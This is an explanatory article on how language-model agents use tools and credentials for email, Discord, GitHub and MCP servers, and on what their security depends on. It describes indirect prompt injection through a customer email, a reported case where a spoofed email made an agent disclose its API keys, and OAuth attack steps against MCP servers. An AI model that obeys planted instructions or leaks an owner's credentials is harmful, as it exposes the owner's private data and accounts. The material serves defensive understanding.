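# How language-model agents are connected to email, Discord, GitHub and web APIs, and what their security assumes

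## How does a language model come to send an email or open a GitHub issue?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it can choose actions that software carries out through tools. Agents now read and send email, post on the chat service Discord, change code on GitHub (a site where developers store and discuss code) and call web APIs, the interfaces that online services offer to other programs. They use the accounts of a person or an organisation to do this. An agent's owner is the person who configures it and whose accounts it uses. An outsider is anyone without authority over the agent who can still send it messages or write text that it reads.

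A language model only takes in and produces text, and has no mailbox or password. An agent framework, such as OpenClaw or LangChain, runs the model in a loop, assembling the text it receives and executing the actions it requests. A connector turns each requested action into a request to the outside service. Much of an agent's security depends on the framework and the connector. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

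### From chatbot plugins to gateways

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, bringing tool use to a mass audience. *ChatGPT plugins* (OpenAI, 2023) presented them as tools for fetching current information, running computations and using third-party services. Within months, Willison (2023) described the first working attack he had seen that used plugins to extract private data. In it, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had one plugin fetch a web page containing planted instructions, which triggered a second plugin and exposed the user's email.

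Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gave connectors a common format, so a developer could write one for GitHub and use it with many AI applications. It first shipped in November 2024, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*. Notebookcheck reported that on 18 December 2025 OpenAI opened a directory of "apps", previously called connectors, for Gmail, Google Drive and other services.

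OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through ordinary messaging apps, appeared in late January 2026. It gathered 100,000 GitHub stars in its first week, according to the programming-education site freeCodeCamp. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than installations. Imitators and related projects quickly followed. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 such projects, including OpenClaw, some of them small enough to run on a microcontroller.

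The best adoption figures are for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads at over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year, and adds that the connector directory of its chatbot Claude lists more than 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day. Automated build systems account for an unknown share of downloads, so download counts better indicate how much developers build on MCP than how many people have an agent.

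### One request from start to finish

The running example here is an assistant owned by a software developer. It can read and send mail from the owner's mailbox. It runs a bot on a Discord server where users of the owner's software ask questions. It also acts through a GitHub account with two repositories: a public one, where anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request with a comment thread), and a private one that holds unreleased code. It also has a web-fetch tool, which downloads a page and returns the text.

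The owner sends the bot a private message on Discord, asking it to open an issue in the public repository for a bug report that a customer has emailed.

The framework receives the message and builds the context, meaning all the text that the model gets for its next step. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the standing part of the context is the framework's base instructions, a prompt about available skills (instruction files for particular tasks), background files and any settings for the run. The framework also includes the conversation so far and the tool descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, each description has a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema, which formally lists the arguments that the tool accepts. The model has no other information about what it can do. If the framework leaves the GitHub tools out of the context, the model has no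 working way to call them.

The model's first output is a request to search the mailbox. The framework runs the search, the mail connector returns the customer's message, and the framework adds that message to the context. Then the model runs again and produces something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_issue",
  "arguments": {
    "repository": "owner/public-app",
    "title": "Export fails on files over 2 GB",
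    "body": "A customer reports that export stops at 2 GB."
  }
}
```

To open a GitHub issue, the model produces a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and its arguments. Nothing happens on GitHub until the call is run. OpenClaw first checks the arguments against the tool's schema. This catches a missing title or a number where text belongs, but not an issue that the owner never wanted or a body that contains something private. A framework can add further checks at this point. In OpenClaw, a plugin can intercept a call and block it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may show an approval card that describes the proposed action and offers choices ranging from declining it to always allowing it.

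If the call passes, the connector builds a web request to GitHub and attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof of authority. The model does not need to see the credential, and in a careful design it never does. GitHub checks whether the token permits new issues in that repository and, if so, creates the issue. GitHub cannot determine from a valid token and a well-formed request whether the owner asked for the issue, the model made a mistake, or a sentence in a stranger's email prompted the request.

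GitHub returns its response as text. The framework appends it to the context and runs the model a third time. This time the model produces an ordinary sentence instead of a tool call, so the framework posts it on Discord and the loop ends. If GitHub had rejected the request, the framework would normally have added the error to the context too. MCP applications should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again.

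### Where the code runs and who holds the credential

The loop is much the same everywhere, but systems differ in whose computer runs the connector and where the credential is stored. Developers have settled on four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the connector's code runs | Where the credential sits |
|---|---|---|
| Functions written into an application | Inside the developer's own program | In that program's configuration |
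| MCP server | In a separate program, on the same machine or across the internet | With the server, or with the application that calls it |
| Connector hosted by a chatbot provider | On the provider's systems or a remote server they call | In the provider's token store |
| Self-hosted gateway | On the owner's machine or a rented server | In files or environment variables there |

Developers can write an agent's tools as functions inside an application. In LangChain, a familiar open-source library for building agents, the developer writes an ordinary function such as `create_issue` and registers it as a tool. The library then runs a cycle of reasoning, tool selection and tool execution. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describes the same cycle, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit that lets developers embed the loop of Anthropic's coding agent in their own programs and control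 its tools, permissions and cost. The function has whatever access the program has, so if the program serves many people with one GitHub token, all of them act with that token's authority.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) moves the function into a separate program, the server. The AI application, called the host, creates one client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. In the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent and security policy and combines what the servers return. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This keeps the mail connector apart from the GitHub connector, but the separation ends at the host. The model's context can contain both the text of an email and the description of the GitHub tools, and MCP leaves it to the application to manage that context.

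The MCP specification also leaves much of the human oversight to the application. MCP tools are "model-controlled", so the model can call them without a person choosing each one. Under the specification, there "should" always be a human who can deny a call. In standards language, "should" is a strong recommendation and "must" is a requirement, so an application that never asks for approval can still conform.

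With a hosted connector, the owner clicks "connect" in a chatbot's settings and signs in to the outside service, usually through OAuth, a protocol for granting access without sharing a password. The provider then stores the access token, so the owner doesn't have to keep it on a laptop but has to trust the provider with it. Anthropic keeps the tokens for remote connectors encrypted in its own vault and deletes them when the owner disconnects. It also logs the parameters and responses of tool calls. Its Desktop Extensions instead run locally and keep their credentials on the owner's device.

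A self-hosted gateway makes the opposite trade-off. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single long-running process that holds every messaging connection, including Discord, WhatsApp, Slack and Signal. By default, this process accepts control connections only from the same machine. Following OpenClaw's *Discord setup*, the owner in the example would connect the bot by creating it in Discord's developer portal, giving it permission to view channels, read their history and send messages, and setting its token on the machine that runs the gateway.

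The agent often has tools for reading files on that same machine, and the OpenClaw project warns that the agent can read any credential stored as plain text in a file it can inspect. Owners can replace plain-text credentials with references that the gateway resolves into memory at startup, but this is optional and helps only once every plain-text copy is gone. Luca Beurer-Kellner, a researcher at the security company Snyk, sent an OpenClaw agent a spoofed email asking for its configuration file. According to freeCodeCamp, the agent replied with the full contents, including API keys and the gateway token.

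People mix these arrangements. In an example from OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway starts a GitHub MCP server as a separate process and gives it a personal access token.

### Instructions and data in one context

The spoofed email worked because a model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream. A database can receive a command separately from the values it works on, so that a value never runs as a command, but a language model has no such separation. Frameworks label which parts of the context came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to respect the labels. But the labels are also input to the model, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

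The same holds for rules that the owner writes. They are sentences in the model's context, and a planted sentence can lead the model to break them. freeCodeCamp's guide to OpenClaw has the owner list things the agent must never do, such as sharing personal information, and overstates the protection by calling these "hard boundaries the agent will not cross". The framework also cannot have the model disregard the customer's email, because the title and body of the issue have to come from it.

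Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is direct when an outsider types the instruction to the Discord bot, and indirect when the instruction is in content the model reads for a task, such as the customer's email, a fetched web page or a comment on a public issue. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An injected instruction, however, may involve only ordinary actions that no safety policy forbids, such as reading a file and posting text on GitHub. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* defines the attack by its effect, which is to override the chatbot's intended behaviour.

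Suppose the email asks the assistant to copy a file from the private repository into the new public issue. The sender cannot read the private repository, but the assistant can. If the assistant complies, it becomes a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority induces to misuse its own. GitHub's access control would correctly allow the assistant to read the file and create the issue, but the sender could then read the file's contents in the issue.

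Anthropic's *MCP connectors* explains that in the government version of Claude, the chatbot inherits the user's permissions in each tool, so users can't gain access through it that they lack themselves. This doesn't protect against an outsider who wants the access the user already has.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different authority and need a check. In the assistant, a Discord message crosses one when it reaches the gateway, the customer's email when it enters the context, and a tool call when it passes from the model to a connector that holds the owner's token. The email is the hardest to check because its harmful and useful parts are both plain English.

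Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. To file the bug report, the assistant needs to read mail and open issues in one public repository, but not to send mail or see the private code. Some tools make such limits easy to set. For example, gog, a command-line program for Google accounts that OpenClaw distributes, has a read-only mode and a switch that blocks sending from Gmail. But a general assistant has no single task. The owner may later want a reply drafted and sent, or a change made to the private code, and it is easier to grant every permission at the start. Li and colleagues list this broad access as one of four properties of these agents, along with reading untrusted content, continuing tasks autonomously and accepting extensions, and call the four "individually manageable but jointly destabilizing".

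### Three permission checks

Between a piece of text and a change on GitHub there are three places where software can refuse.

One question is who may instruct the agent. When a stranger first messages an OpenClaw bot on Discord, the bot can reply with a pairing code and wait for the owner's approval before continuing the conversation. This check on senders doesn't cover a customer's email that the agent reads while doing a task the owner set. A task can also start without a new request from the owner. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes tasks that eligible users can set to start whenever a new Gmail message or GitHub pull request activity arrives.

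The framework then controls which tool calls run. It limits which tools the model can use, blocks some calls by rule and holds others until a person approves them. These checks can stop a bad action whatever caused it, if the rule or the person can tell a bad call from a good one.

Last, GitHub, Discord or Google checks on its own servers whether the credential allows the request. The model's output cannot change what the credential allows. If the assistant's only GitHub token cannot read the private repository, no email can cause the assistant to fetch the code with that token. But a token that can be used to open issues can be used wherever their text came from, including the owner's mailbox.

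## How does an agent get permission to act on someone's account?

An owner can give an agent a credential for GitHub, Google or Discord in two ways. The older way is to copy a secret string from the service's settings and paste it into the agent's configuration. The other is OAuth, in which the owner signs in to the service and approves a named application, and the service gives that application its own token.

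A copied secret may be an API key, a personal access token or a bot token. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) describes an API key as a single string that gives direct access to an API without belonging to a particular identity. A personal access token belongs to a user and gives access only to what that user can access. A bot token, such as the one the developer in the running example takes from Discord's developer portal, belongs to an application with its own account. OAuth access tokens usually carry scopes (named permissions, such as reading mail), as do many personal access tokens.

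| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lasts | How the owner revokes it | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The service, from a settings page | Usually until someone deletes it | Delete or replace the key | Environment variable or configuration file |
| Personal access token | The service, to one user | Until an expiry date, or with no end | Delete it in the account settings | Environment variable or configuration file |
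| Bot token | The chat service, to a registered application | Until someone resets it | Reset it in the developer portal | The machine that runs the bot |
| OAuth access token | An authorization server, after the user approves an application | Often minutes or hours | Disconnect the application | The application's or provider's token store |

The differences between API keys and OAuth tokens matter most after a leak. A thief can use a copied API key until someone notices and deletes it, which also cuts off every other program that shares the key. An OAuth access token may expire within the hour, and the owner can disconnect one application without affecting the rest. Many OAuth clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that they exchange for new access tokens and that needs as much protection as an API key.

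Static keys remain common in large commercial products as well as hobby projects. Okta's *Threat Research* reports that three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot accept an API key. An administrator creates the long-lived key in the protected service and uploads it to Microsoft, and Copilot then sends it with every request. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reported that most MCP servers took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often set from a configuration file that the AI application managed. A credential fixed on the server tends to give every user of that server the same access. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* contrasts this with a credential that each client supplies, which is safer in theory if the client keeps a short-lived OAuth token in a vault.

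### How many MCP servers use static keys?

The claim that 53% of MCP servers rely on static keys or tokens and only 8.5% on OAuth comes from Skverer's October 2025 study at the security company Astrix. Skverer's team collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README file, the description developers write for users. They did not run the servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages are based on fewer servers than the "5,200" in the study's title. The model could not determine the credential type for 26.4% of the servers. Among those it could classify, about 86% used static credentials.

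*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 28,715 candidate addresses through two security search engines and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers by sending each address an MCP greeting. Of these servers, 40.55% let anyone see and call their tools without a credential, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used static tokens or keys. OAuth's slight lead over static credentials differs from Skverer's results, but it doesn't prove a rapid change since 2025, because Skverer's sample came from published code, much of which people run on their own machines with a key in an environment variable.

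Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database, which was online without authentication and exposed more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses.

Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a worse figure from July 2026, when 380 of 414 audited public servers (91.8%) had no OAuth. The 380 include servers that use a static key. The audit covered only 414 of the 640 servers Padilla had confirmed. Its scanner had no credentials, so it could get further with servers that didn't require any, which may have raised the share.

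Hosting companies can change the share of servers that are open without any effort from developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers among those hosted by Smithery, which puts an OAuth login in front of every server it hosts. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open. That was only seven servers, so the percentage is rough, but the difference fits the paper's explanation that the platform's default determines whether a server is open.

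### What the specification leaves optional

Authorization is optional in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Authorization* specification, so a public MCP server with no login still conforms to the protocol. A server that supports authorization over the web "should" follow the OAuth rules, and most of the "must" rules apply only after a developer has made that choice. *Characterizing Network Centralization* describes the June 2025 version as requiring OAuth for all hosted remote servers, but that version already called authorization optional.

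When an AI application starts an MCP server on the same machine and communicates with it through standard input and output, the server should take its credentials from the environment instead of using the OAuth flow. The server already runs under the owner's identity and isn't reachable over the network, so a browser login between the two programs would add little security. But if the local server calls GitHub, it needs a GitHub credential, which in practice is often a long-lived token in a file that other programs can read.

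### Getting a token under the July 2026 rules

Suppose the developer connects the assistant to a remote MCP server that offers GitHub tools. Four parties take part: the client inside the AI application, the MCP server, the owner's browser, and an authorization server that signs the owner in and issues tokens. The company that runs the MCP server may run the authorization server itself or use someone else's.

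The client first sends a request without a token. The server answers with the standard "401 Unauthorized" error and usually a link to its resource metadata, a small public document that lists the authorization servers it accepts. If the link is missing, the client looks for the document at fixed locations on the server's domain. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, this keeps the agent from having to guess where to get a token or being tricked into getting one from the wrong place.

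From there the client downloads the authorization server's metadata, which includes the addresses of its login page and its token endpoint (where clients collect tokens). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to check that the issuer name in the metadata is identical to the one it used to find the metadata. This stops an attacker's site from serving metadata under a legitimate server's name. A malicious MCP server can still put an internal network address in its metadata and have the client fetch it, so clients that run in a data centre need to block requests to private addresses.

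#### Registration

The authorization server has to identify the application requesting access. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* sets an order of preference for doing this: details the two sides arranged beforehand, then a Client ID Metadata Document, then dynamic registration, and finally a form for the user to fill in.

With a metadata document, the application's identifier is a secure web address that its developer controls. The authorization server fetches the document from that address. The document lists the application's name and its redirect addresses, where the browser may deliver the result of a login. The server must reject any redirect address that isn't listed. Trust then "flows from the client's domain", in the words of the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the method.

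Dynamic registration requires much less. A program sends its name and redirect addresses to an open endpoint and gets an identifier back. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers that supported it, and 114 accepted any redirect address from an anonymous registrant. An attacker can register an application whose redirect address is the attacker's own site, then send the owner a login link for it. If the owner clicks the link and approves, the browser delivers a one-time authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The researchers excluded servers without dynamic registration and several hundred that they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the result doesn't describe OAuth servers in general.

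Desktop applications commonly receive the code at "localhost", the owner's own machine, and a metadata document on the developer's website can't prove which program on that machine is listening. An attacker's program can therefore present a well-known application's identifier and collect the code. To counter this, the specification calls for the login page to display the redirect address and an additional warning. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, 72 of the 119 servers failed to display the address.

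#### The secret behind the code

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the authorization code on its way back through the browser. Before the login, the client generates a random string called the verifier and sends only a fingerprint of it, the challenge:

challenge = Base64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

The challenge is a SHA-256 hash of the verifier, and SHA-256 is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the challenge to the verifier. After the owner approves, the client sends the code and the verifier to the token endpoint. The authorization server hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the verifier.

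Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise PKCE. But a careful client is not enough if the server doesn't enforce PKCE, because an attacker who writes the login link can omit it, and then the stolen code works by itself. In 81 of the 119 servers, Zhou and colleagues could leave out the challenge or switch to an older method that sends the verifier in the clear. PKCE also doesn't help against the fake registration described above, because there the attacker starts the login and can choose the verifier.

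#### Consent and the return trip

The client opens the owner's browser at the login page. Its request includes the challenge, the requested scopes and a resource parameter, which names the MCP server where the client will use the token. The owner signs in, sees the application's name and approves or declines. The authorization server must check that the redirect address exactly matches a registered one, which stops an attacker from altering a link to send the code elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues could get 28 of the 119 servers to accept an altered address, although 13 of these accepted only weaker variations. The client should also include a random value called `state` and discard any reply that lacks it. This prevents an attacker from inserting the reply to a different login into the owner's session.

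The July 2026 version adds a check on which authorization server sent the reply. An AI application may deal with dozens of these servers, and one of them may belong to an attacker. In a mix-up attack, the client treats the attacker's server as the one handling the login, but the owner's browser completes the login at an honest server. The client then sends the honest server's authorization code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this attack because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

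To prevent this, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. The honest server includes its own identifier in the reply, and the client compares the two before sending the code anywhere. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers include the identifier. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client continues without this protection. The maintainers expect to require the identifier in a later version.

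#### Using the token

The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that it is the token's audience, meaning the server the token was issued for. Without this check, a malicious MCP server could collect the owner's token during normal use and replay it to the server with the GitHub tools. The resource parameter makes the check possible if the authorization server supports the parameter and records the audience.

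The first token may allow the assistant only to read issues. When a tool call needs more, the server returns a "403 Forbidden" error that lists the missing scopes, and the client can ask the owner to approve a new token. The client requests the new scopes along with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access midway through a task. This step-up process limits what a thief can do with an early token, because that token carries few scopes, but nothing in the process later reduces them.

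How much access a client requests also depends on how carefully the server names its scopes. If the first 401 error doesn't list any, the client requests every scope in the server's metadata, so a developer who publishes the full catalogue there will get clients that request all of it from the start.

### When the MCP server is a client too

The MCP server in this example needs a second credential to call GitHub. It is a protected service to the AI application and an OAuth client to GitHub. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 had this double role. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack in which such a proxy is itself the confused deputy and no language model plays any part.

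The attack works when the proxy uses one fixed client identifier at the outside service for all its users, accepts dynamic registration, and doesn't ask users to approve each new application. The outside service must also use a browser cookie to remember earlier approvals.

1. The owner connects an honest application through the proxy and approves the proxy at the outside service. The browser stores the cookie.
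2. An attacker registers an application at the proxy, with a redirect address on the attacker's own site, and sends the owner a link.
3. The owner clicks. The outside service sees the cookie and the familiar identifier, skips its consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
4. The proxy exchanges that code for a token, creates a code of its own for the new application and delivers it to the attacker's site.
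5. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can now use the outside service through the proxy as the owner.

The owner approved the proxy once, and the outside service treated that as approval for any application using the proxy. To prevent this, the proxy must show its own consent page for each application before forwarding the owner to the service. The page must name the application, the scopes and the redirect address. The proxy must set the cookie that tracks the login only after the owner approves, since an attacker could otherwise send the owner a link that skips the page. Retiring dynamic registration will help, but according to the Model Context Protocol guidance, the attack still applies to some proxies.

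The MCP specification forbids token passthrough, in which a developer avoids the second login by having the client obtain a GitHub token and the MCP server forward it. The server must not accept a token issued for another service, and it must not forward any token it receives from the client. It needs its own token for GitHub.

Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for using separate tokens for the MCP server and GitHub. If one token works for both, a client can bypass the server's rate limits and request checks by going directly to GitHub. GitHub's logs may also attribute the server's requests to a different party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen GitHub token could use the MCP server as a relay to extract data. Separate tokens also let an administrator cut off one connection without breaking the other.

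### What changed in July 2026

Before the July 2026 version, a connection opened with a handshake, after which the server could assign a session identifier that the client returned with each request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the removal of both. This is the version's largest change, though it has little to do with OAuth. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it, and operators can spread the load across many machines. A server that has to remember something between requests, such as a half-finished workflow, creates a handle, which is a string that the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument.

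The authorization changes are more modest. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements and argues that all apply established OAuth practice. They include the issuer check and a rule that a client must never reuse one authorization server's registration details at another. The article's publisher, the Agentic AI Foundation, has an interest in presenting the protocol well, but the list of changes supports Tabata's argument.

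The project also deprecated dynamic registration in favour of metadata documents. Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so the open registration endpoints that Zhou and colleagues found can remain in use until at least July 2027.

Enterprise-managed authorization is an optional extension, which Hurier's *MCP 2026–07–28* (2026) lists as stable. It grew out of Cross App Access in the November 2025 version. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes this as moving authorization from the individual to the organisation. An employee signs in to the company's identity system, and an administrator's policy decides which MCP servers the employee's AI application may use. The company can then cut off a departing employee or a suspect connector in one place, but employees see fewer consent pages and may know less about what their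 agent can reach.

### Did the revision move the work to developers?

Several security companies see new risks in the new Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. Based on the release candidate, the internet company Akamai said that server developers and operators must now make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026). Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that a planted instruction in a support ticket could cause an agent to reveal a handle, which Kale treats as a valid credential. Backslash Security adds that the handle appears in the conversation with the model, whereas the old session identifier never did.

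Anything in the model's context, including a handle, can leak through a tool that posts text. But a leaked handle works as a credential only on a server that breaks the rules, because a server that implements authorization must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The server should store the handle together with the user's identity, taken from the verified token. An attacker who copied the handle would then have to present it with their own token, and the server would refuse the request.

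The old version of the protocol also enforced little. Servers assigned the session identifiers, and their developers had to make them hard to guess and tie them to users. The developers' task has therefore changed less than readers of the headlines might think. Akamai's complaint about the guidance is fair, however. As SiliconANGLE reported, developers must verify the state that a client returns, but the specification sets no standard method, so each of them has to work one out.

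The criticism applies most strongly to servers without authorization. They can't tie a handle to a verified user, so anyone who obtains the handle may be able to take over the workflow. About four in ten remote servers are in this group, according to Zhou and colleagues, although most of those they examined held nothing sensitive. The revision's changes to OAuth mostly add requirements for clients, and a client that implements them protects its users at every server that cooperates.

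### What a valid token leaves out

Neither tying a handle to the owner's identity nor any other check in the flow helps if a planted instruction makes the owner's own agent send the request. The checks an MCP server makes before accepting a token give good evidence that the right authorization server issued it, for this server and with these scopes, but the token has no field for the reason behind a request. OAuth keeps attackers from obtaining a code or token, but someone who emails instructions to an agent doesn't need one.

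If the customer's email contains a planted request for a private file and the assistant obeys it, the assistant's tool calls pass every check as long as the token's scopes cover both repositories. The client is properly registered and completed PKCE, the issuer matched, and the audience is correct.

Even a request for more scopes may not alert the owner to the problem. Suppose the token only allows reading, and the planted text leads the model to attempt a change. The server returns a 403 error, and the client opens a consent page with the real application's name and an ordinary-looking permission. The request seems reasonable because the owner has just asked the assistant to do something on GitHub, and nothing on the page mentions the email. If the owner approves, the client receives a valid token with the wider scope, which it can keep using after the task ends.

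## How narrowly can email, Discord, GitHub and other web services limit an agent?

The harm that a misused token can do depends on how finely the service divides its permissions. GitHub can limit a token to one repository, and Discord can limit a bot to one channel. Email providers have no permission that covers only messages from one sender or replies to one recipient, so an owner who wants an agent to read one person's mail usually has to let it read everyone's.

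### Gmail

Gmail's scopes limit which actions a program can take, but not which messages it can act on. In Google's list, `gmail.send` lets a program send mail without reading any, and `gmail.readonly` lets it read every message and the mail settings. `gmail.metadata` lets it see labels and headers, such as the sender and subject, but not the body. No scope restricts a program to a single label, sender or recipient.

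Gmail also grants some permissions only together. `gmail.compose` covers both drafting and sending, so no scope lets an agent write drafts without also letting it send them. `gmail.modify`, which a program needs to archive or label messages, also covers reading and sending, so an owner who only wants a tidier inbox has to let the agent write to anyone. A few scopes work only while the owner is using an add-on inside Gmail, which suits a button that summarises a message but not an agent that answers mail overnight.

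Google classes `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", its strictest class. Developers who store restricted data on servers or transmit it must go through a security assessment. This ranking makes sense if the main worry is a company harvesting people's mail. For an agent exposed to prompt injection, permission to send matters at least as much as permission to read, because an attacker can use it to get private text out of the mailbox.

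Google also runs its own MCP server for Gmail. In July 2026 it had ten tools, none of which could send mail, according to Drag's *Gmail MCP Server*. Google's current guide lists 30, including tools to send, forward and trash messages and to create filters. The July server already requested the `gmail.compose` scope, so users who connected it had approved a scope that allows sending. Only the lack of a sending tool prevented the server from sending mail, and a connector's developer can add a tool at any time.

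The current server requests a person's approval for sensitive actions such as sending. The AI application has to show the request, and Google offers a smaller set of tools for applications that can't. Google also rejects most requests to the server unless the developer has marked the OAuth client as an AI agent's, which lets administrators apply separate policies to agents.

### Outlook through Microsoft Graph

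Microsoft Graph, the web API for Microsoft 365, including Outlook mail, divides actions more cleanly than Gmail does. In Microsoft's reference, `Mail.ReadWrite` lets a program create, read, change and delete messages, but sending them requires `Mail.Send`. An agent with only the first permission can therefore prepare drafts but must leave sending to a person. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a connector that requests `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`. An agent that only needs to see senders and subjects can use `Mail.ReadBasic`, a read-only permission that excludes message bodies, previews and attachments.

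`Mail.ReadWrite` also lets a program rewrite mail that has already arrived, which few owners would expect. Microsoft's *Breaking Change Ahead* (2026) announces that from 31 December 2026 a program will need a separate permission, approved by an administrator, to change the subject, body or recipients of any message that isn't a draft.

The same permission name can cover very different amounts of mail. If a user signs in and approves `Mail.Read`, the program can read that user's mailbox. If an administrator grants `Mail.Read` to a program that runs without a signed-in user, the program can read every mailbox in the organisation. Administrators can limit the program to chosen mailboxes, as Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains. But the limit has no effect while an older organisation-wide grant remains, because the program gets the combined access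 of all its grants. Changes can take up to two hours to reach a busy program.

Microsoft Graph has no mail permission for a single folder or sender. It does let an administrator give a program access to selected items in a SharePoint list, so the lack of an equivalent for mail looks more like a product decision than a technical barrier.

Microsoft has instead restricted who may give consent. Since November 2025, its default policy has stopped employees from granting many mail permissions, including `Mail.ReadWrite` and even `Mail.ReadBasic`, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. Microsoft (2026) extended the policy to more contact and task permissions from June 2026, with an exception for approved, popular mail applications. Existing consents continue to work. An administrator may judge a request better than a hurried employee,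 but must choose from the same permissions.

### IMAP and Proton Mail

Email programs use IMAP, an older protocol, to fetch and organise mail, and SMTP to send it. Developers like them because one connector can work with almost any provider. But a normal IMAP login lets an agent read and delete mail in every folder.

Google's *Restricted Scopes* also requires the full-mailbox scope, the widest permission available, for all use of IMAP, SMTP and POP3 (another protocol for fetching mail). For other uses, Google tells developers to request that scope only if they need to delete messages permanently, bypassing the trash. Microsoft requires a separate permission for sending mail, even with the older protocols. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* quotes Microsoft's description of POP access, which covers reading, changing and deleting mail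 but not sending it.

Proton Mail stores mail in encrypted form, so an ordinary email program can't read it. Proton Mail Bridge, an application on the owner's computer, decrypts the mail and offers it to local programs over IMAP and SMTP. Bridge generates its own password, so the agent doesn't need the Proton account password, but the Bridge password is enough to read and send mail. By default, mail for all the owner's addresses appears in the same folders. Proton's *Difference between combined addresses mode and split addresses mode* describes an alternative that keeps each address separate. Proton presents this as a way to organise an email program, so it may not be a security boundary.

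Proton has a much narrower credential for sending alone. *How to set up SMTP to use business applications or devices* describes a token that can send from one address on the owner's domain and can't read mail. Proton recommends a different token for each program, so that the owner can delete one without affecting the others. Proton built the feature for printers and websites, but it would also suit an agent that only sends reports.

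Other developers have written connectors that reach Proton Mail through Bridge. One on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, can read, send, forward and trash mail. Pkg Stats' *mailpouch* describes another with its own permission controls. Such controls apply only to requests that pass through the connector, so an agent that can read the Bridge password from a file can bypass them.

Proton's password manager, Proton Pass, now issues access tokens for agents. According to Proton, the owner chooses which vaults of stored logins the agent can see. CyberInsider reports that tokens can last from an hour to a year. The choice of vaults limits which accounts the agent can sign in to, but not what it can do in them.

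### Discord

Whoever holds a Discord bot token can act as the bot, with the permissions the bot has in each server it has joined. The token itself has no list of scopes attached. Server administrators set the bot's permissions through roles, and Discord's *Permissions* explains that administrators can override a role's permissions in individual channels.

An administrator can confine the developer's bot to the support channel by denying it the View Channel permission everywhere else, which also removes its other permissions in those channels. Discord applies the overrides for everyone first, then those for roles, then those for individual members, so a permission given to the bot individually takes precedence over a denial for one of its roles. The Administrator permission bypasses all channel overrides, so granting it to get a bot working quickly removes every limit of this kind.

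Another setting, the Message Content intent, controls whether the bot receives the text, attachments and polls in other people's messages. Without it, Discord leaves those fields empty. Developers can switch it on without a review while their bot reaches fewer than 10,000 users.

Even with the setting off, a bot receives the content of all direct messages to it, all messages that mention it, and most replies to its own messages. A stranger can therefore still send it instructions. Switching the setting off does keep out ordinary conversation between other members, which protects their privacy and removes one place where someone could leave text for the model to find.

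Discord can limit which channels a bot posts in, but not who within a channel can read a post. If the assistant posts part of a private email in the support channel, everyone who can view the channel can read it.

### GitHub

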